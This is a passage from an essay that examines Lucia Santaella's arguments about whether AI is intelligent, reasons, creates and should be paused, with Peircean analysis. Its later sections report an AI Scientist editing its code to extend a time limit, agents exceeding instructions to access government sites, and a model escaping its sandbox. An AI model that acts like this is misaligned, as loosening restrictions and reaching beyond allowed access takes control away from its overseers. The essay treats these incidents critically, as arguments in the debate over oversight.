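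Of a book, a camera and a chatbot, only the chatbot exercises anything like intelligence. A cookbook stores what a cook knows, but the reader does the thinking. A camera with a fast shutter extends sight by showing how a galloping horse places its legs, which the eye cannot catch, but someone has to aim it and interpret the picture. A chatbot asked for a letter to a landlord about a leaking roof composes new sentences and fits them to the case. Santaella draws a similar distinction in *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana*: writing externalises memory and the camera amplifies vision, whereas AI has come to simulate the human faculties of language and image-making. She told Barcelos that Google, although it has become the memory of the species, is a mere recording machine, which puts it closer to the book.

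This line divides her fourth step and raises the question of whose intelligence is growing. The article's title suggests that AI is human intelligence in expanded form, but in the text she calls AI's intelligence decidedly different from the human kind and expects the two to complement each other. If they are different in kind, the history from cave to computer explains where AI gets its material, the mass of signs that people have stored outside themselves, but it does not show that what the machine does with this material is still human intelligence.

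Santaella firmly rejects reading her history from caves to computers as a celebration of progress, though some of her wording encourages it, as when she says that the growth of intelligence reached its "evolutionary summit" with computers. She thinks the word "progress" feeds capitalist ideals, and she told Barcelos that it should go, while "evolution" can stay if nobody imagines a straight line. In her account, languages and the connections among them grow more complex, but wisdom does not necessarily grow with them. She cites pollution, the destruction of species and unremedied injustice as proof that it has not, and writes in *Neo-humano* that human intelligence cannot cope with its own poisons.

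Her history of the internet in *Travessias da digitalização* follows the same pattern. The early social networks had civil discussion forums and seemed likely to give everyone a voice. By 2011 the activist Eli Pariser was warning that algorithms enclosed users in "filter bubbles" of agreeable information. Santaella sees the political effects of these bubbles in the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's victory in 2016. In Brazil, she writes, an industry of lies, boosted by bots, helped political forces from 2018 to 2022.

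## Whether AI thinks, creates and should be slowed down

### Intelligence as learning

At the end of *Inteligência contínua* (2021), Santaella adopts a wide definition of intelligence from the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who described it as the quality that lets an entity function appropriately, and with some foresight, in its environment. By this definition, humans, animals and some machines are intelligent. Her example of such a machine is the smartphone, which she thinks deserves to be called smart.

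Two years later she gave a more specific reason for calling machines intelligent. Santaella (2023), in *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?* ("Is artificial intelligence intelligent?"), devotes one chapter to human learning and one to machine learning, then compares them. *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana*, an article from the same year, briefly argues that algorithms are intelligent mainly because they learn, organise themselves, correct their errors and reach their targets. Santaella is referring to backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, which is a program made of many simple connected units. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the connections, layer by layer, to bring the two closer.

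Santaella distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Consciousness is interior, so it is hard to know whether even other animals have it. Intelligence also exists outside the head, in languages and codes, where others can examine it. A machine that feels nothing can therefore be intelligent. Santaella calls people who deny this "negacionistas" (deniers) and suspects that most of them have assumed from the start that only humans can be intelligent. But her own conclusion also depends on how she defines intelligence. If learning and reaching targets are enough, AI is intelligent almost by definition, and someone who uses the word to mean understanding will not be persuaded.

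### The argument that AI reasons

In September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released o1, a model designed to spend more time on a problem before answering. Santaella (2024), in *Novos dilemas da IA* ("New dilemmas of AI"), used the occasion to make a bolder claim, that AI thinks and reasons. Her argument has four premises:

1. Thought is signs in action.
2. Reasoning is thought under self-control.
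3. Logic is separable from psychology.
4. Neural networks combine induction and deduction.

Santaella supports the first premise with the semiotic principle that thought exists only in the form of signs. Her argument also needs the converse, that signs in action always amount to thought, which does not follow from that principle. A departures board displays changing signs without thinking. In Peirce's terms, the board lacks an interpretant of its own, so the question is whether a language model produces interpretants or only strings of words.

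Barbosa (2026), in *Hermenêutica dos signos e algoritmos*, also starts from Peirce but concludes that a language model produces only words. Barbosa, who teaches law, argues that the model turns words into numbers and calculates which word is likely to come next, whereas interpretation requires someone with a body and a history. On this view, the machine is like a ventriloquist, speaking without hearing. Barbosa relies on Peirce's definition of a sign as something that stands for something "to somebody". Peirce did write that, but in a letter of 1908 he called a similar mention of a person "a sop to Cerberus", a concession to readers who could not follow his broader conception. Barbosa also grants in one passage that models may generate chains of "artificial interpretants" not grounded in lived experience. This concedes much of Santaella's case, because she too says that AI is outside the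 world we walk on. They still disagree over whether an interpretant requires lived experience, and Peirce's letter supports her on that point.

Barbosa cites Santaella as an ally and credits her with two early books arguing that machines create images and discourse but not meaning. One of these, *Máquinas e Imaginário*, has almost the same title and subtitle as a 1993 book by another Brazilian scholar, Arlindo Machado, so the attribution is probably a mistake. In any case, Santaella has argued the opposite since 2023.

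Santaella's second premise is that self-control is the mark of reasoning, but most of her evidence has nothing to do with self-control. She points out that AI classifies, selects, correlates and models data, and asks what this could be if not reasoning. But a coin-sorting machine also classifies, and it does not reason. She also lists ten kinds of neural network but leaves out the transformer, the kind behind ChatGPT. She reports better evidence at the start of the essay but does not use it in her argument. According to OpenAI, its o1 model takes extra time before it answers, and can reason about safety rules and apply them in context. A system that checks its answer against a rule and revises the answer has at least modest control over its own thinking.

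To reassure sceptics, she adds that humans choose the architecture, train the algorithms and set the target. This does not rule out self-control, since a student can exercise it in solving an exam problem that someone else set, but it limits that control to the means of reaching the target. Peirce also required control over ends, because he made logic depend on ethics, which he understood as the study of what ends a person should deliberately adopt.

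Santaella uses the third premise to answer people who think a machine cannot reason because it has no feelings. Human thinking is mixed with hopes, fears and memories, but logic describes only the skeleton of an inference, which is much the same in every mind. This meets the objection, since a sum can be checked without knowing the mood of the person who did it. But it doesn't show that machines reason, because a syllogism in a textbook has the same skeleton and the textbook does not reason. Santaella also says that plants and forests act intelligently and therefore perform logical operations, and she finds it curious that people object less to this than to the same claim about AI. However, if a forest can reason, it is hard to see what self-control adds to the definition.

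Santaella's argument about induction is stronger. Peirce distinguished three kinds. Crude induction assumes that the future will not be wholly unlike the past, quantitative induction estimates a value for a whole class from a sample, and qualitative induction weighs pieces of evidence of unequal value. Santaella assigns AI to the quantitative kind. A spam filter fits her description well, because it learns from messages that people have already sorted, and new messages can then prove it wrong. She stresses that AI takes its data from reality and must be tested against it. However, a chatbot learns largely from texts, so its output can match what people write and still be wrong about the world.

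Her case for deduction is weaker. A valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and Santaella finds deduction in neural networks because their statistics are mathematical. But a network can do all its internal arithmetic correctly and still produce an invalid proof. Worked solutions in mathematics, one of the fields for which OpenAI designed o1, are much better evidence that models deduce, because a reader can check every step. Santaella admits that the technical methods are beyond her knowledge, and her conclusion about reasoning is more plausible than her argument for it.

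### Abduction and the unexplained numbers

Santaella wrote in the 2024 essay that one kind of inference, abduction, is part instinct and part reason, and "por enquanto" ("for now") a human privilege. In an interview with Ormaneze (2024), in *O que pode a inteligência artificial?*, she credits it with every discovery science has made. The phrase "for now" leaves the question of whether machines can perform abduction open to evidence, since it would be pointless if abduction by definition required a living creature's instinct. A case from October 2026 provides some evidence.

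Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) concerns a digital signature standard that the US standards institute, NIST, adopted in 2000. The standard derives its elliptic curves, the mathematical objects that make the signatures secure, from numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made them by putting a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", through a function that turns text into a scrambled number.

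An employee of Anthropic, an AI company that competes with OpenAI, gave the problem to an internal research version of its model Claude. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee did not mention the joke sentence. Claude solved the problem in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock in 1997–98. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, rewrote the procedure and confirmed it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). The generator produces one byte at a time, and the procedure tries each run of twenty bytes as a seed and rejects it if the resulting curve is not valid.

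This closely fits Peirce's account of inquiry. The seeds are the surprising fact, and the hypothesis that a generator was started from the clock would explain them. From that hypothesis one can deduce which seeds each moment would have produced and compare them with the published ones. They match, but the procedure gives about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for the missing half.

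Peirce counted the choice of which hypotheses to test first as part of the logic of abduction, so the model's guess would qualify even if it had simply tried a list of common generators. It would also qualify though starting a generator from the clock is a familiar trick, since a power cut is just as familiar an explanation for a warm refrigerator. A stronger objection is that the employee did not give Claude the joke sentence, which had sent human searchers in the wrong direction, so the case does not show that Claude is better than people at guessing. But a machine did find a correct explanation that specialists had lacked for years, so abduction in general is no longer exclusive to humans. Santaella could still claim that only humans can form hypotheses that require new concepts, but she would need a separate argument for that.

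### The system that changed its time limit

The 2024 essay also discusses the AI Scientist, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with researchers from Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It automates research from the first idea to the finished paper, including the code and experiments. During tests, the system tried to edit an experiment's code to extend the time limit. The company explained that the system could have made the code run faster instead.

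Santaella sees this as a wish to endure, which she considers a mark of intelligence and above all of life. She compares the system to the androids in *Blade Runner*, who attack their maker because he gave them short lives. But the time limit applied to an experiment, not to the system's existence. If time had run out, that run would have stopped and the system could have started another. Seeking more time to finish a task does not imply a wish to live longer, and the company's explanation, which Santaella quotes, does not mention survival.

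She offers the comparison as an analogy that came to mind, so she may not mean it literally. But she considers it important enough to put in the essay's title, where she writes that "the organism wants to endure". In a later conference paper, she warns against treating AI as human.

The incident is worrying even if the system had no wish to endure, because it tried to loosen a restriction when it should have worked within it. OpenAI had more serious trouble of this kind in 2026. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. A new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which does not require a wish to go on existing, and OpenAI held it back because it had to balance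 that persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

Santaella ends the essay by asking that AI remain under the "prudent tutelage" of humans. Such incidents support her request, although her reading of the Sakana case does not. This oversight would be slow, however, because by her account a person needs as long to check an agent's work as to do it, and longer if that person did not develop the system.

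### Creating with AI

That later paper, on situated cognition and ethics, appeared in conference proceedings dated 2025. In it Santaella argues that AI does not create alone, and that humans probably won't from now on either, if they ever did. Painters, for example, needed the paint tube before they could work outdoors without their colours drying. Since the camera, each new device has restarted the argument over authorship. She thinks the argument is fiercer this time because a system that makes a picture from a written command seems to compete with human autonomy as well as creativity.

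Image generators learn from vast numbers of existing pictures, so they tend to produce stereotypes. Santaella calls this flattening by the average and compares it to the heyday of mass communication. An artist needs imagination, knowledge of unusual past styles and much stubbornness to avoid it. Her example is the Brazilian artist Giselle Beiguelman, who used AI to make portraits of forgotten women for the exhibition *Venenosas, nocivas e suspeitas* ("Poisonous, harmful and suspicious"). The algorithms were biased against old age, and Beiguelman had to keep making adjustments until she got the faces she wanted.

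The example shows that an artist can contribute a great deal, but not that the creative part always comes from the artist. Santaella writes that the images depend entirely on the command. Yet the same command can produce many different pictures, and the system fills in whatever the artist leaves unspecified. She also told Ormaneze that she looks for creativity more in the finished work, in its power to surprise, disturb or attract, than in the mind of its maker. By her own standard, a striking picture is creative even if the artist put little effort into the command, and most of the credit would then go to the system.

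In 2023 the Jabuti prize, which Santaella has won, disqualified a book cover made with AI. She told Ormaneze that such bans are foolish and that juries should learn to judge work made with AI. She is more concerned about jobs, especially in the creative industries, where people work to order.

### Regulation, pauses and who should judge

AI brings different benefits and side effects to schools, hospitals, courts and banks, so Santaella wants people who know each field to judge it there. She calls this situated ethics and also applies it to public debate, where she thinks people should make clear what they are competent to discuss. She names education, creativity and ethics as her own subjects. She also wants ethics taught at every level of education, particularly to the engineers who will build these systems.

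She also wants binding rules. She asks what biotechnology and genetic engineering might have done without them, and cites the European Union's AI Act as a comprehensive example. According to the review *Há como deter o ChatGPT?* (Ferraro and Coelho, 2024), she made a similar case in her 2023 book on ChatGPT. In the book, she warns that the system has no ethics of its own and can state falsehoods convincingly, and that the companies behind AI are gaining control over people's minds and bodies through their data. She nevertheless urges schools to use ChatGPT and rejects "pedagogical inertia".

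Santaella counts existential risks among the reasons for regulation. She places them in social, political, cultural and personal life, so she may not mean human extinction. She came closer to that idea in *Inteligência contínua*, where she cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody can safely ignore the prospect of superintelligence, and the physicist Max Tegmark's call for a wide public conversation about AI's ethical challenges. She also endorsed Bostrom's effort to identify the dangers and develop strategies against them.

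She opposes stopping research. When Ormaneze mentioned scientists who had asked for a halt, she replied that such requests express the unconscious guilt of developers who have already enriched themselves. If the guilt is not unconscious, she said, the requests are "pura encenação" (pure theatre). She said they may serve as warnings but offer no solutions, and she quoted Peirce's motto against them, "Do not block the way of inquiry".

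Her charge fits only some of the people who made these requests. In the best-known open letter, published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it and founded his own AI company that year, so suspicion is reasonable in his case. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who also signed, are university researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Santaella had used Russell's definition of intelligence in *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana*. Tegmark, whom she cites on the challenges of AI, was the institute's president.

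Peirce's motto supports her position less than it seems to. When he explained it in 1898, he was attacking doctrines that close a question for good, such as the claim that something can never be known, and a six-month pause does not do that. Biotechnology, her own example of successful regulation, also had a pause. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and most of this research resumed only after a conference at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on safety rules.

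Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in August 2026 after one of them escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came after a research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects this pause with agents' unauthorised visits to government sites.

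There are reasons to suspect that OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra was also theatre. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. However, it also introduced solutions of the kind Santaella had found missing, and these outlasted the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, reports that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

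Pausing and regulating are also compatible. In a policy statement, OpenAI calls for international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop, and a law could set such conditions. The events of September support Santaella's preference for law in one respect, because the company itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. They are harder for situated ethics to address, because the research model gained internet access inside the company, before it had reached any school, hospital or court where specialists could judge it.
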